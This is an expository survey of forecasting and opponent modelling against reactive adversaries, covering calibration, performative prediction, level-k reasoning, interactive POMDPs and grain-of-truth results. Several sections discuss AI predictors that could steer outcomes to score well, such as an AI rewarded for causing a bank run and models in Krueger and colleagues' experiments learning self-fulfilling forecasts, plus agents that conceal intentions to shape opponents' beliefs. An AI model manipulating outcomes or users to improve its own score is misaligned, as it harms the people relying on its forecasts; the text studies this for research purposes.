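How much this matters depends on what the adversary can see and control. A fraudster who can test each transaction on a copy of the bank's detector is close to the worst case. A fraudster who learns a week later that a payment failed is much further from it, and may also be unable to make a stolen card look like an ordinary one.

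### Randomising the forecast

The forecaster can improve its *calibration* by choosing the forecast at random and keeping the choice hidden until the adversary has acted. A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time, and likewise for every other percentage. Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster who randomises can achieve this in the long run on any sequence of events. Any forecaster who does not randomise will be poorly calibrated on some sequence.

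In one simple method, the forecaster chooses from a fine grid of percentages and records how often the event has followed each one. Suppose the event has followed forecasts of 49% four more times than it should have, and forecasts of 51% two fewer times. The forecaster announces 49% with probability one third and 51% with probability two thirds. If the event happens, the first record gets worse or the second gets better, depending on which forecast was drawn. If it doesn't happen, the effects are reversed. Because the record with the larger error gets the smaller probability, the expected harm and benefit nearly cancel whatever the adversary does. The forecaster can always find a neighbouring pair like this, unless some record is already exact, because an event cannot happen less than 0% or more than 100% of the time.

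Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, consider an adversary who sees everything except the random draw. Against this adversary, randomised methods can make the calibration error shrink in proportion to 1/√T over T forecasts, so halving the error takes four times as many forecasts. Gupta and Ramdas prove that this rate is the best possible in general.

The guarantee disappears if the adversary sees the draw before acting. It can then make the event happen after every forecast of 49% and never after a forecast of 51%. *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (Foster and Hart, 2018) calls forecasts that the adversary sees in advance "leaky", and notes that the calibration error against such an adversary is always at least 50 percentage points. The guarantee also disappears if the adversary can reproduce the forecaster's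 random number generator, because it can then work out each forecast in advance.

Foster and Hart also prove that a forecaster can achieve a weaker guarantee, *smooth calibration*, without randomising, against any strategy, even if the adversary sees each forecast before acting. Smooth calibration averages over nearby forecasts before comparing them with events. Against the adversary above, a forecaster can say 50.01% on odd days and 49.99% on even days. The event then happens on every even day and no odd day, so it happens half the time when the forecast is about 50%. But someone who bet on the event at even odds when the forecast was above 50%, and against it when the forecast was below, would lose every bet.

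### Calibrated but uninformative

A forecaster may be perfectly calibrated and still give people very little information. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) gives an example in which it rains every other day. One forecaster gives a 100% chance of rain before each rainy day and 0% before each dry day. Another gives 50% every day. Both are calibrated, but only the first helps anyone decide whether to take an umbrella.

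Their average squared errors, or *Brier scores*, are 0 and 0.25. Foster and Hart split the Brier score into two parts:

$$\text{Brier score} = \text{calibration score} + \text{refinement score}$$

The calibration score is the average squared gap between a forecast and how often the event happens after that forecast. The refinement score measures how mixed the outcomes are among occasions with the same forecast. Both forecasters have a calibration score of 0, so the whole difference between them comes from refinement.

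A forecaster can bring its calibration score close to zero by randomising its predictions, but an adversary can keep the refinement score high by tossing a fair coin every round. No forecaster can then expect a Brier score below 0.25.

An adversary with a habit is easier to predict, and a forecaster who has noticed the habit can become calibrated without losing the advantage of knowing it. Foster and Hart's method replaces each forecast with the frequency of the event on earlier occasions when the forecaster gave the same number. In the long run, this lowers the Brier score by at least the original calibration score, even against an adversary.

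Calibration can also hide how much influence the forecaster has. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster can efficiently find forecasts that pass a chosen set of calibration tests however outcomes react, even if the reaction has jumps. But Perdomo also constructs a case in which the forecasts match the outcomes perfectly, explain none of their variation, and have a performative risk at least as high as that of every alternative model. The resulting data alone would not show that a different forecast would have made outcomes more predictable.

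### Forecasts that make themselves true

If more than one forecast would come true once published, the choice among them affects what happens. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers withdraw their money if a run looks likely. When the AI publishes the probability p, the true probability becomes

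$$f(p) = p - \tfrac{3}{2}(p - 0.1)(p - 0.6)(p - 0.9)$$

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-consistent. With repeated retraining, a forecast that starts at 50% drifts down to 10%, and one that starts at 70% drifts up to 90%. Whether the bank is likely to survive therefore depends on the starting forecast, which may be an accident of how someone set up the system.

An AI that chose its forecast to minimise expected squared error, taking its own influence into account, would not choose any of the three. The forecasts of 10% and 90% both have an expected error of 0.09. If the AI announced that a run was certain, the probability of a run would be 94.6% and the expected error only 0.054. Among low forecasts, the best is about 3%, with an expected error of 0.078. The scoring rule would therefore reward the AI for causing a bank run and for overstating the risk.

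These scoring rules are *proper*, meaning that honest forecasts earn the best expected score when forecasts don't influence the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper rule there are cases where the best-scoring forecast isn't self-consistent, even though exactly one self-consistent forecast exists. For events with two outcomes, a designer who knows a limit on the forecast's influence can choose a rule that makes the discrepancy as small as desired. This is impossible with three or more outcomes. Retraining, by contrast, treats the latest outcomes as given, so it can reach a self-consistent forecast without favouring the one that is easiest to score well on.

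The forum post *Predictors as Agents* argues that a system trained only to predict could start to behave like an agent. In its office example, Bob asks an AI whether Alice is plotting against him. If the AI predicts that she will denounce him, he spreads rumours and she then denounces him. If it predicts that she will support him, he makes peace and she supports him. According to the post, a powerful predictor would choose whichever outcome was easier to predict.

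The post's author later withdrew the argument. Suppose a model predicts the denunciation 70% of the time and the reconciliation 30%, and each prediction comes true. The training data then contain the two outcomes in the same proportions, so training improves the model's descriptions of each outcome but does not make it predict the reconciliation more often, even if reconciliations are easier to predict.

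Whether this objection succeeds depends on the training method. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested it in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* with a model that predicted two random numbers, each averaging zero. The best immediate forecast for each was 0, but a forecast above 0.5 for one removed the randomness from the other in the next round. Models trained by ordinary gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters to reduce the current error, forecast 0 even though a higher forecast would have reduced their error in the next round.

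Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs several models side by side and periodically replaces the worst with copies of the best. Many of the models then made the false forecast, because it improved their later scores and so made them more likely to be copied. Moving the models between copies of the environment, so that none benefited from its own earlier influence, fixed the problem in this experiment but did not work well in their simulation of a news recommender.

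Manipulation might also arise without any selection for it, if a system looks ahead to choose its next prediction. Suppose a firm asks an AI to predict which of two suppliers the firm will choose, then has it predict the letters from whichever supplier it named. One supplier writes standard letters and the other writes erratic ones. An AI that compared the plausibility of each choice together with the letters that would follow might name the first supplier because its letters are easier to predict.

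A coherent predictor would not make this mistake, because the strangeness of the letters is no evidence about which supplier the firm will choose. Each erratic letter is improbable, but if the firm chooses the second supplier, some letter from that supplier is certain to arrive, so the probabilities of all the possible letters add up to 1. Gradient descent on the next word also penalises a false answer immediately, even if easy predictions would follow it. But practical systems may search with rules of thumb that don't keep their probabilities coherent, much as people judge a detailed story to be more likely than a vague one. The experiments by Krueger and colleagues do not test this, because their models did not plan ahead.

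*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes making several predictors compete in a zero-sum game. A predictor would then gain nothing by making the world easier to predict if this helped its rivals just as much.

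## Explicit models of an adversary who models you

A model of an adversary who reacts to forecasts has to include the adversary's model of the forecaster. That model may in turn include the forecaster's model of the adversary, so the modeler has to decide how many levels to include.

### Level-k reasoning

In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. The matcher wins if the sides are the same, and the evader wins if they differ. Suppose an evader shows heads 60% of the time out of habit, without thinking about the matcher. In *level-k reasoning* this evader is at level 0, and a player at any higher level makes the best response to a player one level below. The level-1 matcher therefore always shows heads, the level-2 evader tails, the level-3 matcher tails and the level-4 evader heads. The level-5 matcher shows heads again, and the cycle repeats.

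| Evader | Evader shows | Level-1 matcher (heads) wins | Level-3 matcher (tails) wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0 | Heads 60% of the time | 60% | 40% |
| Level 2 | Tails | 0% | 100% |
| Level 4 | Heads | 100% | 0% |

Against the level-0 evader, the level-3 matcher does worse than the level-1 matcher because it expects an evader that models the matcher, and the level-0 evader doesn't. Extra depth helps only if it puts the matcher one step ahead of the evader it faces. *Decision making in dynamic and interactive environments based on cognitive hierarchy theory* (2019) makes the general point that an agent with a fixed level k may do badly against anyone who is not at level k − 1.

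A matcher who is unsure of the evader's level can assign a probability to each level. In *cognitive hierarchy* models, each player believes that its opponents are distributed over several lower levels. If the matcher gives probability q to level 0 and the rest to level 2, heads wins with probability 0.6q and tails with probability 1 − 0.6q. Heads is better only if q is above 5/6. So a matcher who is 80% sure that the evader is at level 0 should still show tails, because heads wins only 60% of the time against a level-0 evader and never against a level-2 evader.

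People tend to reason only a few steps deep. *On the Effect of Bounded Rationality in Mixed Duopoly Markets* (2024) describes experiments by Nagel, in which choices clustered around one or two steps of reasoning, and by Arad and Rubinstein, in which 84% of people chose strategies corresponding to levels 0 to 3.

These results may understate how deeply an adversary can reason. *Bounded rationality for relaxing best response and mutual consistency* (2021) describes a variant that separates a player's own limit from its beliefs about the opponent's depth, and has the player weigh the effort of further reasoning against the payoff. On this account, an expert who thinks you are a beginner will play like a shallow reasoner, and an opponent who seemed shallow when the stakes were low may reason more deeply when the stakes rise.

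### Estimating depth from play

An observer can infer a player's depth from its actions only if each level acts differently. Matching pennies fails this condition because an evader who shows heads could be at level 0 or level 4. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, find the same fault in a negotiation game that others had used to measure depth. Two players claim items from a pool and get nothing if their claims overlap. If level 0 claims some bundle, level 1 claims everything else, and level 2 claims the original bundle again.

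If moves are whole numbers within fixed limits, the sequence of moves at successive levels must eventually repeat, but a designer can delay this. In one of Zhang and Sarkar's games, five players sit in a ring and each names a number up to 20. Players earn the number they name, with a bonus of 10 if it is exactly 3 below their left neighbour's number and a bonus of 3 if it is exactly 7 above their right neighbour's. Successive levels name 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16 and 13 before returning to 20. Because the numbers go both up and down, a player can't find the answer by subtracting a constant at each step.

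Four language models played this game and three others against opponents at levels 0 to 9. When the prompt described the opponent's level, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 27B and DeepSeek v4 Pro made exactly the right move in 71% to 93% of trials, depending on the game. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 41% to 54%. When it was wrong, it computed the individual best responses correctly but took the wrong number of steps, usually one too few.

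The models then had to infer the level from 30 of the opponent's past moves. Even with the least noisy opponents, accuracy varied widely between games. It was 80% to 91% in a simple number-choosing game, 55% to 66% in the ring game, 10% to 18% in an auction and under 3% in a game about dividing 20 units. Against level-0 opponents, the models often reasoned several steps too far, the same mistake the level-3 matcher makes.

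All four models were more accurate in the trials where their written reasoning described the opponent as thinking about their choice. Qwen, for example, was right in 30% of those trials and 12% of the others. This is only a correlation, and the trials that prompted such reasoning may have been easier.

Stronger models now exist and may do better. But the opponents in the test stayed at one level and never reacted to the model, whereas a reactive adversary can move up a level as soon as it starts losing. *CHBench* (2025) instead estimates language models' own depth of reasoning, by fitting level-k and cognitive hierarchy models to their choices. Zhang and Sarkar object that researchers doing such work have not checked whether each level leads to a different action in their games.

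### Beliefs about beliefs

Level-k reasoning describes the opponent with a single number, its level. In a longer encounter the opponent also learns, and its next action depends on what it has seen. The standard model of an agent that can't see the whole situation is a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. The agent assigns a probability to each possible state of the world, updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after every observation, and takes the action with the highest expected long-run reward. The model treats other agents only as noise.

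*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) extends this to *interactive POMDPs*, in which each state includes a possible model of the other agent. That model may contain the other agent's goals and beliefs, including its beliefs about the first agent.

They illustrate the idea with a game in which a tiger is behind one of two doors and a prize is behind the other. The reward is 10 for finding the prize, −100 for meeting the tiger, and −1 for listening for a growl, which indicates the right door 85% of the time. If only the next move counts, an agent should open a door only when it is at least 90% sure, since 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, the same as listening, so one growl is not enough. In the version with two agents, the tiger moves to a random door whenever either agent opens one, so each agent also listens for creaks that indicate, with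 90% reliability, what the other has done.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compare their method with an agent that treats the other agent as noise, assuming it opens each door 10% of the time. If this agent hears a creak on its first turn, Bayes' rule gives it a 70% chance that a door opened and the tiger moved. An agent that models the other's beliefs can reason that the other has heard nothing yet and would not risk opening a door, so it can dismiss the creak as a false alarm.

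To update its beliefs, the agent goes through every candidate model of the other agent. For each model, it works out what the other agent would have done, how well that action fits its own observation, what the other agent would have observed, and how the other agent's beliefs would have changed. If those beliefs include beliefs about the first agent, working out how they changed requires a nested run of the same procedure. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi limit the nesting to a chosen level, and an agent at level 0 treats all other agents as noise.

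Even then, with M candidate models at each of l levels, the agent has to solve on the order of M^l POMDPs, or about 1,000 for ten models and three levels. Solving just one is PSPACE-hard over a limited number of steps, so the computation is thought to grow exponentially in the worst case, and no algorithm can solve POMDPs in general over an unlimited number of steps. *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) notes that nesting worsens two difficulties that POMDPs already have, the number of possible states and the number of possible histories.

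Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2014), in *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, track a random sample of states at each level instead of the full set. This reduces the computation needed to update beliefs, but not to search through policies. *Online Competitive Information Gathering for Partially Observable Trajectory Games* (2025) notes that researchers had tried such sampling methods only on simple games with discrete moves.

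*NestRL* (2026), which deals with AI systems that work alongside people, replaces the explicit calculation with a neural network. The network compresses the interaction history into a short list of numbers used in place of the nested beliefs, and each level trains against a fixed set of policies from the level below. This takes much less computation, but the network only learns to recognise partners like the ones in that set.

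Interactive POMDPs also assume that neither agent can observe or alter the other's model directly. This assumption fails when a fraudster has a copy of the bank's detector.

### Opponents who think one level deeper

An agent that models others only up to its own level may fail to predict a more sophisticated opponent, as Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi acknowledge. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024) show in *ℵ-IPOMDP* how such an opponent can exploit this limit. In their game, a sender receives one unit of money in each of 12 rounds and offers the receiver a share. If the receiver refuses, both get nothing.

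The receiver knows of two kinds of sender. Some care about money, start with offers near zero and raise them if the receiver refuses. Others make offers at random. Refusing can raise the offers of a sender who cares about money but not those of a random one, so the receiver accepts anything from a sender it believes to be random.

A sender that can simulate this reasoning opens with a fairly high offer, which a sender motivated by money would almost never make. The receiver concludes that the offers are random and keeps accepting them after the sender cuts them sharply. In the simulations, such senders kept 40% to 70% more than the receiver expected.

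The receiver applies Bayes' rule correctly throughout. It goes wrong because the true sender is not among its hypotheses, and Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses it is given. A sender that really chose at random from the 11 possible offers would make 11 consecutive offers of 0.2 or less in fewer than one game in a million. The receiver could therefore notice that something is wrong without knowing what.

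Alon and colleagues build on this by adding an alarm that compares the opponent's behaviour with what the receiver's model predicts. When the alarm goes off, the receiver stops relying on its model and switches to a defensive policy, such as refusing to play on. In simulations of this game and a zero-sum one, this threat made senders exploit the receiver less. An opponent that reasons more deeply can learn to stay just below the alarm's threshold, but this limits how much it can take. An alarm that is too sensitive will also go off when honest partners merely behave unusually.

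### An adversary that imitates a neutral agent

If the modeller knows what kind of agent the adversary wants to pass for, it can put the deception into the model. Shen and How (2019), in *Active Perception in Adversarial Scenarios using Maximum Entropy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, consider a guard at a checkpoint who must decide whether someone approaching is hostile. They assume that a hostile person compromises between the policy that best achieves the hostile goal and the policy of a neutral passer-by:

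$$\pi_{\text{adv}} = \arg\min_{\pi}\;\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{goal}}) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{neutral}})$$

Here KL(p‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(p/q) over actions drawn from p. It measures how quickly someone watching p could tell that it was not q. The weight β sets how much the adversary cares about blending in. The solution is a weighted geometric mean of the two policies, in which each action has a probability proportional to

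$$\left(\pi_{\text{goal}}\;\pi_{\text{neutral}}^{\,\beta}\right)^{1/(1+\beta)}$$

Suppose there are two actions, the goal policy is (0.9, 0.1) and the neutral policy is (0.2, 0.8). With β = 1, the geometric means are √0.18 ≈ 0.424 and √0.08 ≈ 0.283, which rescale to (0.6, 0.4). If the adversary's policy came second inside each divergence, the result would be the ordinary average, (0.55, 0.45). The order matters most for actions that a neutral person would never take. Under Shen and How's formula, the adversary never takes them, since a single one would give it away, but with the order reversed it would sometimes take them.

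Imitation slows the guard down. The table assumes that the guard knows both policies and begins with a 1% suspicion.

| β | Adversary's policy | Average evidence per action | Actions needed to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.90, 0.10) | 1.65 bits | About 4 |
| 1 | (0.60, 0.40) | 0.55 bits | About 12 |
| 2 | (0.45, 0.55) | 0.23 bits | About 28 |

A wrong β can slow the guard's learning, or even make the guard more certain of the wrong answer the longer it watches. If the guard expects an adversary with β = 0 and meets one with β = 2, each action shifts the odds by an average of 0.66 bits in favour of the person being neutral. Shen and How reduce this danger by training the guard against adversaries with many values of β and of a second parameter, which sets how reliably the adversary pursues its goal.

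In their simulation, the guard has ten rounds and can use a hand signal, a loudspeaker or a flare. Neutral people stop for these 60%, 75% and 90% of the time, and the guard is penalised for alarming them. Shen and How trained the guard to choose its actions partly at random and compared it with a planner that always acted the same way at a given level of suspicion. The trained guard was only slightly better against an adversary that had learned to exploit the guard and could see how suspicious it was, but it was much better at recognising the threat when facing a hand-written deceptive adversary.

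The hand-written adversary stopped whenever suspicion was high and otherwise kept walking, but it always kept walking after a flare. The planner never used the flare, so it never saw the one reaction that would have exposed this adversary. The large advantage may therefore depend heavily on the script, and the small one is probably a better guide to how the guard would do against an adaptive opponent. Shen and How also note that someone still has to specify the opponent model by hand, which may be difficult in more complicated settings.

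### Imagining how an opponent will improve

Yu and colleagues learn the adversary model instead of writing it by hand. Their method, *model-based opponent modelling*, starts with a learned simulator of the game and a level-0 model fitted to past opponents' recorded actions. For each action the opponent could take, the simulator plays out random continuations a few moves ahead, with the agent following its current policy. The method picks the action whose best continuation earns the opponent the most, and trains a copy of the level-0 model on these choices to produce the level-1 model. Repeating the process with the agent responding to level 1 gives level 2, and so on.

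The method then mixes the levels according to how well they fit the opponent's recent play. After the opponent takes action a in situation s, the weight on level m becomes

$$p(m \mid a) = \frac{\pi_m(a \mid s)\,p(m)}{\sum_i \pi_i(a \mid s)\,p(i)}$$

where π_m is the policy imagined for level m and p(m) is its previous weight. A matcher in matching pennies who starts with equal weights on the level-0 and level-2 evaders would put 71% on level 2 after seeing tails once and 99% after seeing it five times running. Yu and colleagues give recent moves more weight, so that the mixture can follow an opponent who changes level.

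They tested the method in a simulated football game, with the agent as goalkeeper against one shooter. It won 59.5% of games against shooters with fixed policies, 51.3% against shooters that kept learning and 64.2% against shooters that also predicted the goalkeeper's actions. The best of the four alternatives won 44.4%, 36.6% and 31.1% respectively. Without the imagined levels, the method did about as well against fixed shooters but worse against the other two kinds, so they seem to help for the intended reason.

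Yu and colleagues found that two, three and four levels performed about equally well in the simpler of their two main games. They recommend two or three, because each level inherits errors from the level below and from the simulator. They prove that the weights converge to the right levels if the opponent's true policy is among those imagined. In the experiments, the weights did not always settle on the level that matched the opponent, partly because the level-0 model fit unfamiliar opponents poorly.

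The test opponents were new to the agent, but they had been trained in much the same way as the opponents it had practised against. The method also requires knowledge of the opponent's objective. In a zero-sum game this is the agent's own loss, but in other games the agent must have access to the opponent's rewards while it collects its training data.

### Tracking an adversary from glimpses

The football method needs a full record of the shooter's moves, but a smuggler at sea may be visible only occasionally. In *Learning Models of Adversarial Agent Behavior under Partial Observability* (2023), Ye, Natarajan and colleagues trained a neural network to predict an evader's location, now or up to an hour ahead, from scattered sightings. They simulated drug smuggling off Central America and a prison escape on a map of 2,428 by 2,428 squares, with 450 recorded chases for each of five settings.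 In the hardest setting, the pursuers detected the evader only 12.9% of the time.

An evader that disappears into a forest may be heading for any of several hideouts, and a single best guess could fall between them, where the evader is unlikely to be. The network therefore outputs a mixture of bell-shaped distributions over the map. An extra term in the training objective encourages the parts of the mixture to represent different possibilities by rewarding predictions that can be traced to the part that produced them.

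Ye and colleagues report a log-likelihood (log loss with the sign reversed) that is 31.68% higher on average than that of the alternatives. This percentage is hard to interpret because it depends on the units of distance, but another of their measures is clearer. When predicting an hour ahead in the prison escape with a medium detection rate, their models gave the area around the evader's true position a probability of at least one half in 88% to 90% of time steps, compared with 45% to 62% for the alternatives. The average distance between the predicted and true positions hardly improved, so the main gain was a better account of where else the evader might be.

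The evader in these simulations follows a script. It heads for a hideout through dense forest, runs for the nearest cover when it notices a pursuer, and goes to a hideout it knows if it can't escape the pursuers. It reacts to where the pursuers are but not to their predictions. A smuggler who knew about the network could choose routes to which it assigned low probability.

*When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?* (Petran and Edelkamp, 2026) compares opponents that only look for food with one that tracks the learner. Two players collect food on an 11-by-11 grid, and fog limits each player's view to its surroundings. The learner has an added network that predicts where the opponent is heading. On the map with scattered food, where an even split is 3.5 items each, the network helped the learner collect 0.3 to 0.6 more items a game against the food-seeking opponents, in the settings where training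 went well. Against the tracker, which raced to the food nearest the learner and waited there, the gain was 0.12 items in thick fog and 0.02 in thin fog, both well within the variation between training runs.

Petran and Edelkamp's explanation is that the learner doesn't know where a food-seeker is heading, but it does know where the tracker is heading, because the tracker follows the learner and the learner knows its own plans. In settings where ordinary training was unstable, the network helped against the tracker too, by 0.5 to 1.1 items. But most of that advantage remained when they blanked out the network's predictions during play, so it came from steadier training and not from predicting the tracker. The experiments are small, with three training runs per setting, but they suggest that inferring an opponent's goal helps an agent least when the opponent is pursuing that agent. Knowing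 how the tracker responds when the learner changes direction would be more useful, because an agent can mislead an opponent that follows it.

*Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) pursues this idea by having the agent steer its opponent's beliefs. The agent calculates how its actions would change those beliefs over the next several steps, and how the changed beliefs would affect its own reward. It then informs the opponent, conceals its intentions or causes confusion, depending on which increases its reward. The method improved play in some controlled games where the players' interests partly overlapped. In richer games with hidden roles, the results depended heavily on how well the agent could estimate future rewards. The calculation also assumes that the opponent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. An opponent with an alarm like Alon and colleagues' would stop acting on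 those beliefs once it suspected that someone was steering them.

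## Why optimising opponents may fail to predict each other

Foster and Young (2001) proved in *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents* that in some very simple games, at least one of two players never learns to predict the other, even if both have unlimited reasoning, make no mistakes in their calculations and can play forever. A player that models its opponent only to a fixed depth can lose to one that reasons further, but removing that limit does not guarantee that the players will learn to predict each other.

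### Matching pennies with private prizes

Foster and Young begin with matching pennies for a dollar a round, with player A as the matcher and player B as the evader. The game has a single *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, in which both players show heads with probability one half. Foster and Young require only that each player predict the other's probabilities, which is possible at this equilibrium even though neither can predict the other's next coin.

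They then replace the dollar with prizes. If both coins show heads, B buys A an ice cream cone, and if both show tails, B buys A a milkshake. If A shows heads and B shows tails, A buys B a Coke. If A shows tails and B shows heads, A buys B a bag of chips. The players' tastes never change, but neither knows how much the other likes each prize. They play once a day and, for now, care only about that day's prize.

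Over the first ten days B alternates between tails and heads. A therefore expects tails on day 11 and shows tails to match it. But if B is good at predicting A, B expects this and shows heads. A's forecast is wrong because A acted on it. Any forecast that leads a player to choose one side for certain has this problem, because whatever the two coins show, one of the players would rather have shown the other side.

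Both players can therefore predict well only if at least one is randomising. A rational player randomises only when heads and tails are worth exactly the same to them. Suppose B expects A to show heads with probability 0.6, values a coke at 1 and counts buying either treat for A as −1. If a bag of chips is worth c to B, showing heads is worth 0.4c − 0.6 and showing tails is worth 0.2. These are equal only if c is exactly 2, so if c is 2.001, B shows heads for certain.

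If B's taste for chips, c, comes from a continuous range, the probability that B's forecast ever makes the two sides equal is zero. The forecast depends only on B's initial beliefs and the moves so far. It can't depend on B's own tastes, because A doesn't know them, so they are no evidence of what A will do. There are only finitely many possible histories after any number of days, so one could list every forecast that B might ever make. Each forecast makes B indifferent for only one value of c, and the probability that B's actual c is one of those values is zero. The same reasoning applies to A, so every day both players choose a side for certain, and at least one of them has made a bad forecast.

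### The theorem and its proof

The economist J. S. Jordan had already used this argument for players who think only about the current round. Patient players are harder to analyse because they compare whole futures instead of single prizes, and they might reward and punish each other predictably, without randomising. Foster and Young's theorem covers players with any degree of patience.

They say that a player learns to predict if the average squared error of its forecasts goes to zero:

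$$\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lvert p_t-q_t\rvert^2=0$$

p_t is the player's forecast of the opponent's probabilities in round t, and q_t is the probabilities the opponent uses. The definition allows errors that become rare, so a player who forecasts badly in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, but perfectly otherwise, counts as having learned, while one who keeps making a large error once every hundred rounds does not.

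The theorem starts from a zero-sum game with two players and finitely many actions, in which every equilibrium gives every action positive probability, as in matching pennies. Before play begins, each payoff changes by a random amount between −λ/2 and λ/2, drawn from a continuous distribution, and each player sees only its own payoffs. Each player then does whatever is best given its forecasts, which it may update by any rule that uses only the actions it observes. If λ is small enough, then for almost every draw of the payoffs it is certain that at least one player never learns to predict and that play does not settle close to a Nash equilibrium. Forecasts are substantially wrong "a positive fraction of the time", in the words of the abstract.

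Foster and Young prove this by contradiction, supposing that both players learn to predict each other. Either player can expect to lose at most λ/2 per round by always flipping a fair coin. One player's winnings are almost exactly the other's losses, so if both forecast accurately, neither can expect to win much. But if one player became nearly certain to show heads in some round, the other would foresee it, win that round and flip a fair coin from then on, which would earn more than this limit allows. So both must randomise for many rounds in a row.

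A player who randomises through m rounds must be indifferent between showing heads every time and showing tails every time. When m is large, the difference in value between these two plans rises steadily with one component of the player's payoffs. The difference can therefore be zero for at most one value of that component, and that value is drawn with probability zero.

### Why natural priors leave out the truth

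Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that Bayesian players learn to predict each other with probability one under a condition that sounds mild. The condition is that each player's prior over the other's possible strategies contains a *grain of truth*, meaning that it gives some probability, however small, to the strategy the other is actually using. Their play then approaches an approximate Nash equilibrium.

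The condition limits the player's total prediction error. If the prior gives the true strategy a weight of w, it gives every history at least w times the probability that the true strategy does. Over the whole game, the player's log loss therefore exceeds that of someone who knew the strategy by at most log₂(1/w) bits. For a weight of one in a million, this limit is about 20 bits, so the player cannot keep making serious errors over an infinite game.

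Both theorems are correct, so the priors in Foster and Young's games must lack a grain of truth. John Nachbar had argued in 1997 that priors usually lack one, because players with natural priors choose strategies that those priors exclude.

Suppose each player in matching pennies believes that the other is flipping a coin with a fixed but unknown bias, and allows for every possible bias. A matcher who puts the chance of heads at 51% shows heads for certain, and later shows tails for certain once the estimate falls below 50%. Because the matcher switches in this way, no coin with a fixed bias matches the behaviour that the other player is trying to predict.

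Suppose the stakes are equal, both players start with a slight expectation of heads, and each then forecasts from the other's record. The evader shows tails 3 times, heads 7 times, tails 11 times and heads 15 times, with each run four rounds longer than the last. Anyone watching could spot this pattern, but the matcher cannot because none of its hypotheses allows for runs. Just before the eleventh tails in a row, it still gives tails only a 63% chance.

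*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes a small set of strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that does contain a grain of truth. In a single round of this game, a player always scores higher by defecting, but both players score higher if both cooperate than if both defect. Each strategy in the set cooperates until a chosen round, or until the other player defects, and defects forever after that. A player who believes its opponent is using one of these strategies does best to cooperate until the opponent seems likely enough to defect soon, and then to defect first. This best response is also in the set, so two such players can learn to predict each other. If the set also includes tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response is no longer in it.

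### A prior that contains its own best responses

Enlarging the set to include the missing best response usually doesn't help, because the best response to the larger set is even more complex. For example, a player that responds optimally to every computable opponent is not computable. Leike and colleagues avoid this regress with a *reflective oracle*, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can toss coins and consult the oracle themselves.

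A question to the oracle specifies a program, an input and a probability p. The oracle must answer yes if the program outputs 1 on that input with a probability greater than p, and no if the probability is less than p. If the probability equals p, the oracle may answer at random.

A reflective oracle may answer at random when two outputs are equally likely, so an adversary can't create a contradiction by waiting for a forecast and doing the opposite. For example, a program might ask the oracle whether it is more likely to output 1 than 0, then output whichever the oracle says is less likely. Any definite answer would be false. The oracle instead answers yes half the time, so the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, which is when random answers are allowed.

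A player can use the same device to choose its move. Let V(H) and V(T) be the expected values of heads and tails, on a scale from 0 to 1. The player writes a program that outputs 1 with probability

$$\frac{V(H)-V(T)+1}{2}$$

and asks the oracle whether this is more than one half. If the answer is yes, it shows heads, and otherwise it shows tails. When the two values are equal, the oracle may answer at random, so the player randomises, which costs it nothing. This means that a best response is itself a program that consults the oracle. Leike and colleagues show that a prior over all such programs can also be turned into a program of this kind. The set therefore contains the best responses to its own prior, along with every computable strategy, and each player has a grain of truth.

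A grain of truth may not be enough if the players don't know the rules of the game. In one example from Leike and colleagues, the matcher repeats heads, heads, tails forever, while the evader always shows heads. The matcher wins two thirds of the rounds but could win all of them by always showing heads. The evader could also win every round, by repeating tails, tails, heads. Neither tries anything else, because under each player's prior, departing from its routine is very likely to lead to disaster. Leike and colleagues solve this with *Thompson sampling*, in which a player draws a hypothesis at random from its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were true, and then draws again. This makes the players explore enough that the probability of each playing close to a best response approaches one.

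Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, return to the case Kalai and Lehrer studied, a known game that repeats forever. They point out that the 2016 paper did not fully state or prove a solution for it. They construct the prior explicitly and prove that Bayesian players who hold it converge to an approximate equilibrium, even if they don't know that their opponents are Bayesian. In matching pennies, players who care little about the future eventually show heads about half the time.

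This doesn't contradict Foster and Young, whose proof needs payoffs drawn from a continuous range. There are only countably many computable games, and the oracle can influence the players' forecasts enough to make two actions exactly equal in value. It doesn't contradict Nachbar's impossibility result either, because that result assumes that for every randomising strategy in the set there is a deterministic one that only takes actions the randomising strategy would take with reasonable probability. Wyeth and colleagues give a randomising strategy with no such counterpart among the programs that consult the oracle.

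No computer could run these players exactly. Some reflective oracles are *limit-computable*, meaning a program can produce a series of guesses that converges to the oracle's answers. But nobody can tell from the guesses how close they are to those answers. Leike and colleagues call their solution "purely theoretical" but hope it will lead to practical approximations.

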